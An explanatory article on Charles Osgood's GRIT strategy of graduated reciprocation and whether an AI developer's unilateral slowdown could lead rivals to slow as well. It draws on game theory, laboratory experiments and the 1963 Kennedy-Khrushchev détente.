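# Graduated reciprocation and costly signals as a route from unilateral to mutual AI slowing

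## How could one party's slowdown lead to a mutual one?

Graduated reciprocation is a strategy for easing a rivalry without first negotiating an agreement. One side makes a small conciliatory move, announces it, and goes further only if the other side reciprocates. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed it in 1962, during the nuclear arms race, under the name GRIT ("graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction"). Applied to artificial intelligence, the idea is that a company or nation that slows its own work without any promise from its rivals may lead them to trust it more and slow in turn. Unilateral slowing would then be the first stage of mutual slowing, in which two or more rivals limit their work at the same time, by treaty, law or matched voluntary steps.

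Until recently, this question was mostly theoretical. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of three competing American AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow. They had no binding agreement to slow together, so each had to decide whether to slow before the others did.

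### What a developer can slow

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer uses thousands of specialised chips to train a model on a very large body of data. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The developer then tests the model and releases it to customers, and meanwhile uses its own models to write code and run experiments for the next one.

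A developer can slow down by postponing a training run, holding back a finished model, using less computing power, or limiting how much AI research its AI systems do. The choice matters to a rival because a company that delays a release may keep training and use the unreleased model internally, losing sales but not necessarily any of its lead. Limits on automated research directly affect the speed of progress, but outsiders cannot see them take effect. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves, and argues that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, takes a broader view of slowing down, which includes a fall in general funding, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to whole categories of research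 until there is strong confidence in their safety.

Developers can also slow down by degrees. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that developers delay their next major release by two weeks, then lengthen the minimum gap by another two weeks after each release, to a maximum of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Release dates are public, and participants can shorten the gaps if somebody defects. The post describes a coordinated scheme, but a single company could take the first two-week step alone.

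### The security dilemma

Rivals may race even when they would all prefer a slower pace. Political scientists explain this by the security dilemma, in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe (Robert Jervis, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, 1978). Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever Britain intended, and the German fleet alarmed Britain in turn.

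In AI, too, defensive steps can alarm a rival. A government that subsidises data centres and restricts chip exports for fear of falling behind gives its rival grounds to fear domination. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" may be defensive in purpose, but gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. Likewise, a company that hurries because it thinks it is more careful than its competitors looks to them like just another company racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is also likely to promote secrecy, which removes information that might have reassured rivals.

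Jervis found a small example of mutual restraint being overlooked entirely. A British army memorandum of 1903 discussed building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and concluded in favour of building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

### The chain and where it can break

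The case for slowing first is that such a spiral can also run backwards. It needs five things to happen in order.

1. The initiator, the party that moves first, slows where its rival can see it. This fails if the restraint is hidden, or if the rival takes a real delay for business as usual. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, call the imperfect observation of an adversary's acts misperception, and treat it as a source of conflict separate from distrust.
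2. The rival thinks better of the initiator's intentions. A delay has many possible causes, among them a shortage of chips or a training run that went wrong. A rival that believes in one of those learns nothing about intentions, and one that suspects a trick may trust the initiator less than before.
3. The rival answers with restraint of its own. An exploiter, which would rather race while the other side slows, simply takes the advantage. A conditional cooperator, which prefers mutual slowing to racing, may stay silent as well, if its investors or its government will not let it move.
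4. The initiator recognises the answer and takes a larger step. A rival that postpones a model for reasons of its own has not reciprocated, and an initiator that thinks it has will go too far. The opposite mistake is as damaging. When one side does not know that the other has misread it, Acemoglu and Wolitzky show, beliefs drift apart and a single error can set off a long period of conflict.
5. Mutual slowing holds. Both sides must go on preferring it as the steps grow, and no third developer may run off with the lead they have given up. Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so that even a sincere partner may change course.

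If each of the five links held four times in five, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. The order of the links makes this somewhat less serious, because the steps start small. The initiator would lose only a little time if the second or third link broke, but it could lose its position if the fifth did.

### Two games and a threshold

Whether a rival has reason to slow down in return depends on what it could gain by racing alone. Two simple games make this precise. In each, two parties simultaneously choose whether to slow or race. Each number is an outcome's value to the party choosing the row, and the other party's payoffs are symmetric.

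| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (assurance game) or 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 2 |

The two games differ in only one cell, the payoff for racing while the rival slows. In the assurance game that payoff is 3, less than the 4 from slowing together, so each party wants to do whatever the other does. Two outcomes are therefore stable: both slow, or both race. This game is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoff is 5, so racing is better whatever the rival does (5 against 4 if it slows, 2 against 0 if it races). Both parties therefore race and get 2 each, though they would have got 4 each by slowing together.

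Now let p be the probability that the rival slows. In the assurance game, slowing is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is the better choice when

4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

That figure is the trust threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and slowing is better only if p exceeds 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so in a single play no amount of trust makes slowing the better choice.

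The threshold of 2/3 depends on the chosen numbers. It is what a party loses by slowing alone (2 points) divided by the sum of that loss and what it gains by joining a rival that slows (1 point), or 2/(2 + 1). If mutual slowing were worth 6 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 2/5. Katzke and Futerman rest much of their case on the idea that the more dangerous the race, the less certain a state has to be of its rival, and the less perfect any inspection has to be. Reducing the harm to a party that slows alone also lowers the threshold. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, with everything else as in the table, the threshold would be 1/2. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and observed that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does.

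For both developers to slow down, each has to trust the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model has "normal" players with assurance-game preferences and "bad" ones that always choose conflict, which correspond to conditional cooperators and exploiters. If either player thinks it likely enough that the other is bad, both choose conflict, even when both are normal. So a developer that is quite sure of its rival's good intentions still has reason to race if it knows the rival is unsure about it. The first two links of the chain address the rival's doubt about the initiator, but the initiator's doubt about the rival remains until the rival responds.

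A party whose trust lies below 2/3 may still have a reason to go first if it can do so on a small scale. Suppose both sides are racing, at 2 points a round, and the initiator slows a little. It loses 0.2, a tenth of the 2 points it would lose by slowing fully while the rival raced. If the rival reciprocates, both slow fully in the next round, and the initiator gains 2. The small step is then worthwhile if the chance of reciprocation is better than one in ten. This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that only a conditional cooperator would reciprocate. An exploiter could match a small step at little loss in order to draw out a large one, and the initiator would then enter the full-scale round knowing no more about the rival's intentions than before.

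### What repetition changes

Developers plan one model after another, so they choose repeatedly whether to slow, and this can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side slows for as long as the other does, and races for good after the first breach. A side that breaks the pattern gains 1 point immediately (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 points in every later round (2 instead of 4). With these numbers, patient parties do at least as well by continuing to slow if the chance of a further round is always at least one in three. Racing in every round is also stable, so the repeated game resembles the assurance game, and each side's best choice again depends on what it expects the other to do.

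The threat to race works only if a breach is detected, so Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses the ability to tell cooperation from defection. The two sides must also not know which round is the last. If they do, both race in it, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, see a particular difficulty for AI. They treat artificial general intelligence (AI that can stand in for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance) as a one-time event that ends the game. A party that expects the next model to settle the contest is in effect playing a one-round game.

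### Which game are AI rivals in?

Much of the dispute over slowing first is about whether the contested cell of the payoff matrix holds a 3 or a 5. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own capability minus a weighted share of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a state months behind might stay behind permanently, which would make any arms-control arrangement extremely unstable. The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) cites him and disagrees.

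Its reply depends on the chance that the winner loses control of what it has built. If a catastrophe would be as bad as winning is good, that chance must exceed 50% before racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint. If the catastrophe would be nine times as bad, the chance need only exceed 10%. Katzke and Futerman dispute the 5 for a different reason. They argue that a technology powerful enough to give one state a decisive military advantage would also give its rivals a motive to attack before the work was finished.

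Even if they are right, holding back in an assurance game can require a lot of trust. Grace gives an example in which any attempt to build advanced AI has a 50% chance of destroying everything. A side then gets −1 if it builds alone, −6 if both build, −10 if it alone holds back, and 0 if both hold back. Each side wants to match the other, but by the calculation used above, it should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to do the same. If the chance of destruction is 60%, that threshold drops to 50%. Grace stresses that her parameters are made up.

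Formal models of AI races can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how the gain from being first compares with the shared danger. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find conditions under which the leader pauses and the laggard races, and they judge that the room for a moratorium is currently limited. The game may also depend on the kind of step being considered. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. A company might therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when it considers delaying a training run and a stag hunt when it considers opening its safety tests to outsiders.

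These works all assume the payoffs rather than measure them, and in practice decisions depend on what the decision-makers believe the payoffs are. A chief executive who sees a one-in-five chance of catastrophe and a rival who sees one in a thousand may be playing different games, one as a conditional cooperator and the other as an exploiter. Their present conduct does not reveal which is which, because both sides racing is a stable outcome of the assurance game and of the prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, uses the analogy of cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, where the haste is no evidence that the horses hold treasure. A rival's response to a small, visible act of restraint is better evidence, provided that an exploiter would lose too much by faking that response.

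## How does Osgood's GRIT strategy work?

Osgood set out GRIT in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), having worked towards it in earlier papers, including *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959) and *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960). Osgood (1983) recalled in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* that he noticed the initials spelled "grit" and liked the name because the strategy takes determination and patience.

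### An arms race in reverse

Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral of mutual threat. In a talk reported in the Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he argued that every Cold War move produced a military reaction and a "psychological mirror image". Each hostile step confirmed the other side's image of an enemy, and he thought disarmament negotiations seemed futile in that atmosphere.

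This is close to the security dilemma, but Osgood put more weight on errors in thinking. People find consistent judgements easier to process than mixed ones, a habit Osgood called "psycho-logic". If we believe our side is good, we conclude that the other side must be bad, so sending troops to a friendly country on an enemy's border looks acceptable when we do it and outrageous when they do. Stress makes this worse because people fall back on their most habitual responses as anxiety rises, which makes leaders least likely to think of new ideas when they most need them.

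GRIT follows the pattern of an arms race but replaces the threatening steps with reassuring ones. In deliberate escalation, one side takes limited steps without asking the other, and each step pushes the opponent to respond in kind. Osgood called his version "an arms race in reverse" (quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, 1987). The political scientist Mulford Sibley reasoned similarly in a passage quoted by Horowitz in *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965). Sibley wrote that the arms race came from a series of unilateral acts, not an international agreement, and asked whether unilateral acts could work as well for peace.

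Osgood wanted each step to be a peaceful act that the other side could copy. His examples in 1961 were withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

### The ten rules

Osgood revised his rules over the years. Bidgood (2021) notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* that the ten-criteria version Osgood published in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defected. His 1983 article also has ten rules. The first four protect the initiator, the next three encourage reciprocation, and the last three show that the initiator means what it says.

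1. **Keep the means of nuclear retaliation.** Osgood regarded a nuclear arsenal as a deterrent and also as a base of security from which a state could afford small risks. He wanted it no larger than deterrence required.
2. **Keep enough conventional force to answer a conventional attack in proportion.** The two sides should stay roughly equal where they confront each other, though both can be equal at a lower level. The first steps belong in the calmest regions.
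3. **Scale the risk to the reciprocation received.** If the opponent reciprocates genuinely and on a suitable scale, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the next step carries about the same risk as the last. This makes the process self-regulating.
4. **Vary the kind of step and the place.** Repeated concessions over submarines, say, would weaken the initiator at sea. Steady pressure in one area could also threaten the opponent and narrow its choice of replies.
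5. **Make a sincere intention to reduce tension plain.** Threats and conciliatory gestures destroy each other's credibility, so the initiator has to signal a complete change of policy at the start. It then needs tight control over its own officials, because one hostile act could undo the effect.
6. **Announce each step publicly before taking it, as part of a policy.** A sudden move can unsettle an opponent even if it is conciliatory. The announced policy gives the opponent a way to interpret the step.
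7. **Invite reciprocation without demanding a particular form of it.** A demand implies a threat of retaliation if the opponent refuses. Osgood also believed that nothing softens an opponent as much as its own voluntary act of reciprocating.
8. **Carry out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything.** He considered this the best evidence of sincerity. The initiator calculates the risk before the announcement, so it should not need to reconsider afterwards.
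9. **Continue for a considerable time without an answer.** Osgood compared the effect to steady pounding on a nail. Each act may be small, but the pressure to reciprocate builds up.
10. **Make each step as unambiguous and as open to verification as possible.** Suspicious rivals can misread deeds as well as words. The early steps, which carry little risk, should be the plainest, and can gradually reduce resistance to inspection.

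A further rule in the 1962 book, missing from the 1983 list, was that the opponent should be unable to predict the area, place or time of a step before it is announced. A likely reason for the rule is that an opponent who sees a concession coming can discount it in advance.

None of the ten rules deals separately with an opponent who exploits a concession. The closest are the requirements to keep a graded military response and to stop enlarging the steps. A firm but proportionate response to exploitation is consistent with both, but it is hard to reconcile with Osgood's warning against mixing threats and conciliation. An initiator that has to punish a breach mid-process risks confirming its rival's view of it as an enemy.

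Suppose an AI developer announces in March that it will delay its June model by two weeks, as the first step in a policy of slowing down, and invites its rivals to take a step of their own. It delays the model in June even if they have said nothing. If a rival responds by opening its safety tests to outsiders, the developer might make the next delay four weeks. If nobody responds, it takes another step, perhaps of a different kind, that also sets it back about two weeks.

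### Tit-for-tat, appeasement, treaties and disarmament

Several better-known strategies resemble GRIT but differ in who moves first, what decides the next move, and how exposed a party is if the other side does nothing.

| Strategy | Who moves first | What decides the next move | What a party has left if the other side does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | One side, by a small step | Reciprocation so far | Its deterrent, less the cost of the small steps |
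| Tit-for-tat | Each side, by cooperating once | The other side's last move | Its position, less one round's loss |
| Appeasement | The side under pressure | The other side's demands | Whatever it has not yet conceded |
| Negotiated treaty | Neither, until both agree | The agreed terms | Its full position |
| Unilateral disarmament | One side, all at once | Nothing | No arsenal |

A party playing tit-for-tat in a repeated game cooperates in the first round, then copies the other party's previous move. Like GRIT, tit-for-tat rewards cooperation, but two parties that are already racing and copy each other will race indefinitely. GRIT is meant to end such a race by having the initiator take a cooperative step after the other side has failed to cooperate, and then take another.

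An initiator that persists in this way loses less if its steps are small. In the earlier example, it would lose as much from ten small steps that the rival ignored as it would gain from one round of mutual slowing. Persistence also helps when one side misreads the other. If both sides use tit-for-tat and one mistakes a delay for a trick and races, the other races in the next round, and the two can keep retaliating in turn. An initiator that persists with small steps gives the other side repeated chances to correct its mistake. Against a determined exploiter, however, a party loses less with tit-for-tat, because it stops cooperating after a single loss.

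Appeasement means trying to satisfy an opponent by giving it what it demands, so the opponent gets more by asking for more. In GRIT, the initiator chooses the concessions and makes larger ones only if the opponent makes some of its own. A government that ignores this rule and responds to silence with ever larger concessions is practising something close to appeasement.

Formal negotiation, unlike GRIT, requires both sides to agree on what to do before either acts. Osgood thought each side could then wait for the other to concede. He compared GRIT to courtship rather than marriage, because each party watches the other and takes its own steps, sometimes leading and sometimes following. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) find that unilateral steps are quicker than treaties and let two states with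 dissimilar forces each choose a step that suits them. But unilateral steps usually come without agreed verification, and a state can abandon them as easily as it began them.

Critics often confused GRIT with unilateral disarmament, but Horowitz distinguishes the two. Unilateral disarmament means quickly dismantling a whole military establishment, or at least the nuclear arsenal, whatever the opponent does. Its advocates expect the other side to do the same, but by the time they learn whether it will, they have nothing left to withhold. Unilateral initiatives like GRIT's are much more limited, and Horowitz requires that no step be so extensive that it makes reciprocity impossible.

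### Early objections and Osgood's replies

One objection to GRIT was that steps small enough to be safe are too small to matter. A hostile government can dismiss a minor gesture as propaganda, and Bidgood and Revill report that governments have often done so. Osgood's answer was to repeat the steps and to choose early ones whose meaning is hard to dispute. *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the step he wanted as small and reversible enough to leave security intact, but large enough to convince the adversary of a real change. Such a step may not exist. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want reciprocation to choose measures that are costly and difficult to reverse, which is nearly the opposite of what makes a first step safe.

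Military critics feared that an opponent would take restraint for weakness, and Osgood agreed that this could happen. He wrote that a large, sudden first concession might suggest that the initiator had lost confidence in its own strength, and so encourage aggression. He therefore wanted the first step to be small and announced in advance, with the deterrent visibly in place. These precautions make weakness a less plausible explanation, but they can't rule it out. A rival may still believe that the initiator is short of money and is presenting a necessary cut as a voluntary concession.

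An opponent may also understand the gesture but take the benefit without reciprocating. Osgood's safeguard was that the steps do not grow unless the opponent reciprocates, so the loss from any one step stays small. His claim that the risk stays roughly constant is true of each step, but the total risk grows as unanswered steps add up. A developer that takes five unanswered two-week delays, each of which sets back its whole programme, ends up ten weeks behind where it would have been. Varying the steps spreads the loss over several areas without removing it. The initiator therefore needs a limit on its total loss as well as on each step, but Osgood's advice to persist doesn't include a figure for when to stop.

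Bidgood cites an objection by the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in GRIT itself ensures that a party that behaved well over small matters will behave well over large ones. The temptation to cheat grows as the steps get larger. Osgood would have the initiator check the record of reciprocation before each increase, but a patient exploiter can build a good record at little sacrifice. The scaling rule therefore protects better against an openly hostile opponent than against a deceptive one.

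Horowitz doubted GRIT's psychology, arguing that officials under stress behave irrationally and that one side's reasonableness would not dispel attitudes that had hardened over years into national positions. Osgood described stress in much the same way, but concluded that if fear makes people rigid, it has to be lowered before any new thinking can happen. Horowitz's other objection, that workers in arms factories depended on the Cold War for their jobs and might fear peace initiatives more than the arms race, is harder to answer. Osgood complained of the profits that the military and its suppliers made from the arms race, yet his rules address the opponent's fears and include no way to deal with people at home who benefit from rivalry.

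Horowitz concluded that GRIT had the order wrong. He recommended starting with modest bilateral agreements, such as joint scientific work and limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, to create a climate in which unilateral steps were more feasible. Osgood expected the unilateral steps themselves to create that climate. He answered the general charge that his strategy was too risky by arguing that with GRIT "the risk comes in small packages", that escalation was riskier, and that doing nothing was also dangerous over the long run.

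### What has to hold for AI

Osgood designed GRIT for two nuclear superpowers, and it depends on features of their rivalry that may be missing in AI. It assumes two main parties, so the initiator knows whose response to wait for and the opponent knows that its response matters. Horowitz saw in 1965 that two-player reasoning would fail once other equally strong nuclear powers emerged. AI has the same problem because it has several frontier developers.

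The steps also have to be visible. Osgood could suggest giving up a foreign base because the Soviet Union could see that the troops had gone, but a rival cannot easily tell whether an AI developer has slowed its training or is continuing it in secret.

GRIT also needs time. In each round, the initiator announces a step, carries it out, waits for the rival to notice and decide, and then judges the response. If a round takes three months, two years allow eight rounds. A developer that expects a decisive breakthrough within a year has time for only four, and if it persists through three unanswered steps, it has one round left to take a larger step. If the parties think they have less time, their first steps must be larger to achieve much, but Osgood warned against large first steps.

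The retained deterrent is the hardest feature of GRIT to reproduce in AI slowing. A nuclear state that cancelled a bomber could still destroy an attacker, so a mistake about the opponent's intentions would not be fatal. An AI company has no equivalent weapon. Its nearest substitute is the ability to resume development, so it keeps its chips, staff and unfinished models, and says in advance what would make it restart. A nation that slows its AI work also keeps its armed forces, which protect it as long as a rival's AI cannot overcome them.

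The ability to resume is weaker than a deterrent because it restores a developer's speed but not the time it lost. If a company is 24 weeks ahead and its rival never slows, twelve two-week delays use up the whole lead, and the company resumes level with its rival. A company that starts level falls behind with the first delay. The ability to resume is therefore most useful to a developer with a clear lead, and only while that lead lasts.

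The threat to resume racing is also weaker than the threat of nuclear retaliation, which would do an attacker far more harm than it could hope to gain. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a rival that races while the initiator slows gets 5 points, and when the initiator resumes, the rival goes back to the 2 points it had before, so it is no worse off than at the start. A conditional cooperator still has a reason to take the threat seriously, because it would lose the mutual slowing that it prefers. So does an exploiter that expects many more rounds and values the other side's continued restraint. An exploiter that expects to win before the initiator can catch up has no such reason, and the initiator's only protection against that rival is to keep its total delay smaller than its lead.

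## Has graduated reciprocation worked in experiments and between states?

Experiments and diplomatic history both give GRIT some support. Experimenters can control everything the initiator does, so they can show that a conciliatory strategy causes cooperation, but their subjects are usually students playing for a few cents. Between states the stakes are real, but we can't observe what would have happened in 1963 if Kennedy had given a different speech, and each of the well-known successes has other possible causes.

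### A game of missiles and factories

Most laboratory tests of GRIT use some form of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, used a version built to resemble an arms race. Their 128 male students played in pairs, without seeing or hearing each other. Each player had 20 tokens, all showing missiles at the start, and in every round chose how many to turn over to show factories. (Half the pairs played the same game with plain white and blue tokens.) If a player turned over *a* tokens and the other player turned over *b*, the first player's payoff was

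2*b* − *a*.

A player who disarmed by one token therefore lost 1 unit, and the other player gained 2. If both disarmed completely, each gained 20. If only one did, that player lost 20 and the other gained 40.

Over the last five of the 55 rounds, 26 of the 64 pairs cooperated almost completely, 17 hardly cooperated at all, and 21 fell in between. Pairs in such games tend to settle into either cooperation or non-cooperation and rarely switch, which is the problem GRIT is meant to solve.

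Personality explained little of the difference. The researchers measured five traits, including attitudes to risk and support for international cooperation, and none separated the cooperative players from the rest, though pairs in which both players tolerated ambiguity well cooperated more often. One subject, an active campaigner for disarmament, repeatedly betrayed his partner and rearmed, and explained afterwards that the chance to make a killing had been too great. One student's behavior is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason not to rely on an executive's sincere concern about racing to predict what the executive will do when a rival slows.

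The experiment also hinted that small steps may make restraint easier for the party taking them, apart from any effect on the rival. In some rounds, players could turn over no more than two tokens at a time and had to reach their final number gradually. The other player saw only the result, so the gradual moves sent no signal. Even so, pairs that began with this version tended to end up more cooperative, although the effect was weaker when the tokens showed missiles.

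### How subjects answered a programmed opponent

To test GRIT itself, researchers have to fix one side's behaviour, so they replace one player with a programmed opponent that the subject takes for another person. Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's proposal this way in *Inducing Trust* (1968). *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk 1984) describes two programmed opponents, one that strictly matched the subject's moves (tit-for-tat) and one that followed a conciliatory strategy. Both moved subjects markedly towards mutual disarmament. This is good evidence that a consistent partner can draw people out of an arms race, but it doesn't show that conciliation works better than tit-for-tat.

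Pilisuk's game led to disarmament when players faced a steady partner, but it led to panic when two real players faced each other and were uncertain. Pilisuk let some of these players ask to inspect the other's weapons, refuse an inspection, or launch a surprise attack. Players with the inspection option tended to use it to deceive. Some attacked first out of fear, even when the attack had virtually no chance of success.

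Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, ran a series of experiments that came closer to Osgood's full strategy. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) reduced GRIT to a general statement of intent, an announcement of each choice, and some retaliation when the subject exploited it. The retaliation makes this version firmer than Osgood's.

Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, tried such a strategy on 96 people, half of them women, over 30 rounds.

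- In rounds 1 to 10, the programmed player cooperated half the time.
- In rounds 11 to 20, it either went on cooperating half the time (the control condition) or announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, with some retaliation (the GRIT condition).
- In rounds 21 to 30, it cooperated every time with everyone, and no longer retaliated.

Subjects in the GRIT condition cooperated more from the second block onwards. The third block is the most informative, because the programmed player then treated both groups identically. Subjects who had faced an explained and consistent policy still cooperated more than subjects who had faced an erratic player. An AI developer might likewise get more cooperation from a two-week delay that follows a stated policy than from an unexplained one. It is uncertain how much of the effect came from the announcement, because the GRIT player also behaved more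 consistently in the middle block.

Lindskold also varied the order of play. Some subjects chose before the programmed player, some at the same time, and some after it. Those who chose last could exploit its cooperation without risk in that round, and in the control condition they cooperated less than the others. GRIT raised cooperation even among them. This matters because an initiator in a real conflict usually has to move first and wait, as a developer does when it delays a model while its rivals are still deciding whether to do the same.

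Firmness seems to help conciliation begin if it is proportionate. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976) had 60 women threaten a programmed opponent with a ten-point penalty if it failed to cooperate. When a subject imposed the penalty, the opponent retaliated with a penalty of 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. Later, it made a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, subjects who had met the equal, 10-point retaliation cooperated more in response to these promises than those who had met 5 or 20 points.

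The advantage soon faded. Lindskold and colleagues suggest this was because the opponent never answered exploitation with a competitive choice, so subjects could take advantage of its promises. The opponent that had not retaliated at all did about as well as the one that had retaliated equally. A record of measured retaliation may therefore help without being necessary, but a party's promises will probably lose their effect if it never responds to exploitation.

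Another player's honesty affected how children played, even though it didn't change how often that player cooperated. In *Effects of Target's Disclosure of Intent on Exercise of Influence in Conflict* (Lindskold and Horai, 1974), 40 preadolescents could send promises or threats to a programmed player, which cooperated after two-thirds of these messages and replied either honestly or evasively. Children who received honest replies sent more messages, used promises more, and cooperated more after making threats.

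Lindskold's own 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin* examined GRIT's elements and found the laboratory evidence broadly favourable. That seems a fair judgement of GRIT as a whole, but the evidence is thinner on whether an initiator should persist for long without reciprocation, which is the part that would disadvantage an AI developer most.

### What students playing for cents cannot show

The small stakes in the missile game could bias its results in either direction. One unit was worth a fifth of a cent. A player who disarmed completely while the other kept every missile lost 4 cents in that round, and a pair that cooperated perfectly for all 55 rounds earned $2.20 each. People may take chances with 4 cents that they would never take with a company or a country, but they may also betray someone for 8 cents out of boredom.

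The structure of the game is a bigger difference. After every round, the experimenter gave each player a note stating what the other had done, whereas an AI developer has to guess whether its rival has slowed. A student who lost a round still started the next one with the same 20 tokens, but a developer that loses its lead starts behind, and the loss may compound if its rival uses better models to speed up research. Students also didn't have to persuade a board, an army or an electorate that a concession was wise. The programmed opponent had no ambitions of its own and never had a chance to win outright, so we can learn a good deal from these experiments about how people respond to GRIT, but little about whether a real initiator could keep it up.

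### How much to forgive

Theorists of repeated games have studied one problem that the laboratory mostly removes, which is how to respond to a breach that may have been a mistake. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier show how much damage mistakes can do. Suppose both parties play tit-for-tat, and each occasionally races when it meant to slow. After one mistake the two retaliate in turn, and a second can tip them into mutual racing. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the mistakes are. Each party's average is then the mean of its four payoffs,

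(4 + 0 + 5 + 2) / 4 = 2.75,

instead of the 4 it would get from unbroken slowing.

The usual remedy is generous tit-for-tat. A party that sees its rival race still slows in the next round with some probability q, and retaliates otherwise. Most mistakes then do little lasting harm. But a party that forgives too readily invites exploitation, because a rival that always races gets 5 whenever the party forgives it and 2 whenever it doesn't. The rival's average is

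5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q,

which is more than 4 if q is above 2/3. With these payoffs, then, a party can overlook nearly two breaches in three before constant racing becomes more profitable than cooperation. It has to forgive unpredictably, since a rival that knew which breaches would go unpunished could commit only those.

GRIT is even more generous because it continues when the other side doesn't respond, though less is at stake in each step. The calculation for generous tit-for-tat also assumes that there are many more rounds and that losses do not accumulate. If one undetected breach could give a rival a permanent lead in AI, the safe amount of forgiveness would be much lower, perhaps zero.

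### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

The best-known case between states began eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni examined it in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) as a partial test of the idea that unilateral gestures can reduce tension.

| Date in 1963 | Who moved | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | United States | President Kennedy calls for a new attitude to the Cold War in a speech at American University, and promises not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states do not |
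| 11 June | Soviet Union | Drops its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen; Washington then drops its objection to full status for Hungary's delegation at the United Nations |
| 15 June | Soviet Union | Premier Khrushchev welcomes the speech and announces a halt to the production of strategic bombers |
| 20 June | Both | Sign an agreement on a direct "hot line" between the two capitals |
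| 2 July | Soviet Union | Khrushchev proposes a test ban that leaves out underground tests, the hardest to verify |
| 5 August | Both, with Britain | Sign the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| 9 October | United States | Kennedy approves the sale of wheat to the Soviet Union |

The sequence closely resembles GRIT. Kennedy announced his step publicly, demanded no particular response, and received a response within days. Whether he had GRIT in mind is less clear. Bidgood names him as a president who used the approach, and found a copy of Osgood's book, sent by a correspondent in Ann Arbor, Michigan, listed in his papers, but that is weak evidence that Kennedy read it. Osgood advised the government's arms control agency, but only from 1964.

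Private bargaining explains part of the sequence. Khrushchev had agreed to receive American and British negotiators before Kennedy's June speech, and Kennedy announced those talks in it. Diplomats had been discussing the hot line for months. To help end the Cuban crisis, Kennedy had also privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and he had done so by the end of April 1963. When the public gestures began, Khrushchev therefore already knew that Kennedy had kept one promise. It is consistent with Osgood's psychology that a kept promise would build trust, but the earlier promise weakens the claim that the June speech started the process from nothing.

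The opening steps also required little sacrifice. The United States had not tested a weapon in the atmosphere since November 1962, after a long series of tests, and it remained free to test underground. The Soviet Union was already putting its effort into missiles, so it could do without new bombers. Etzioni regarded the moves as mainly psychological gestures. If he was right, the case shows that small gestures can help lead to an agreement when both sides already want one, but not that they would persuade a rival that doesn't.

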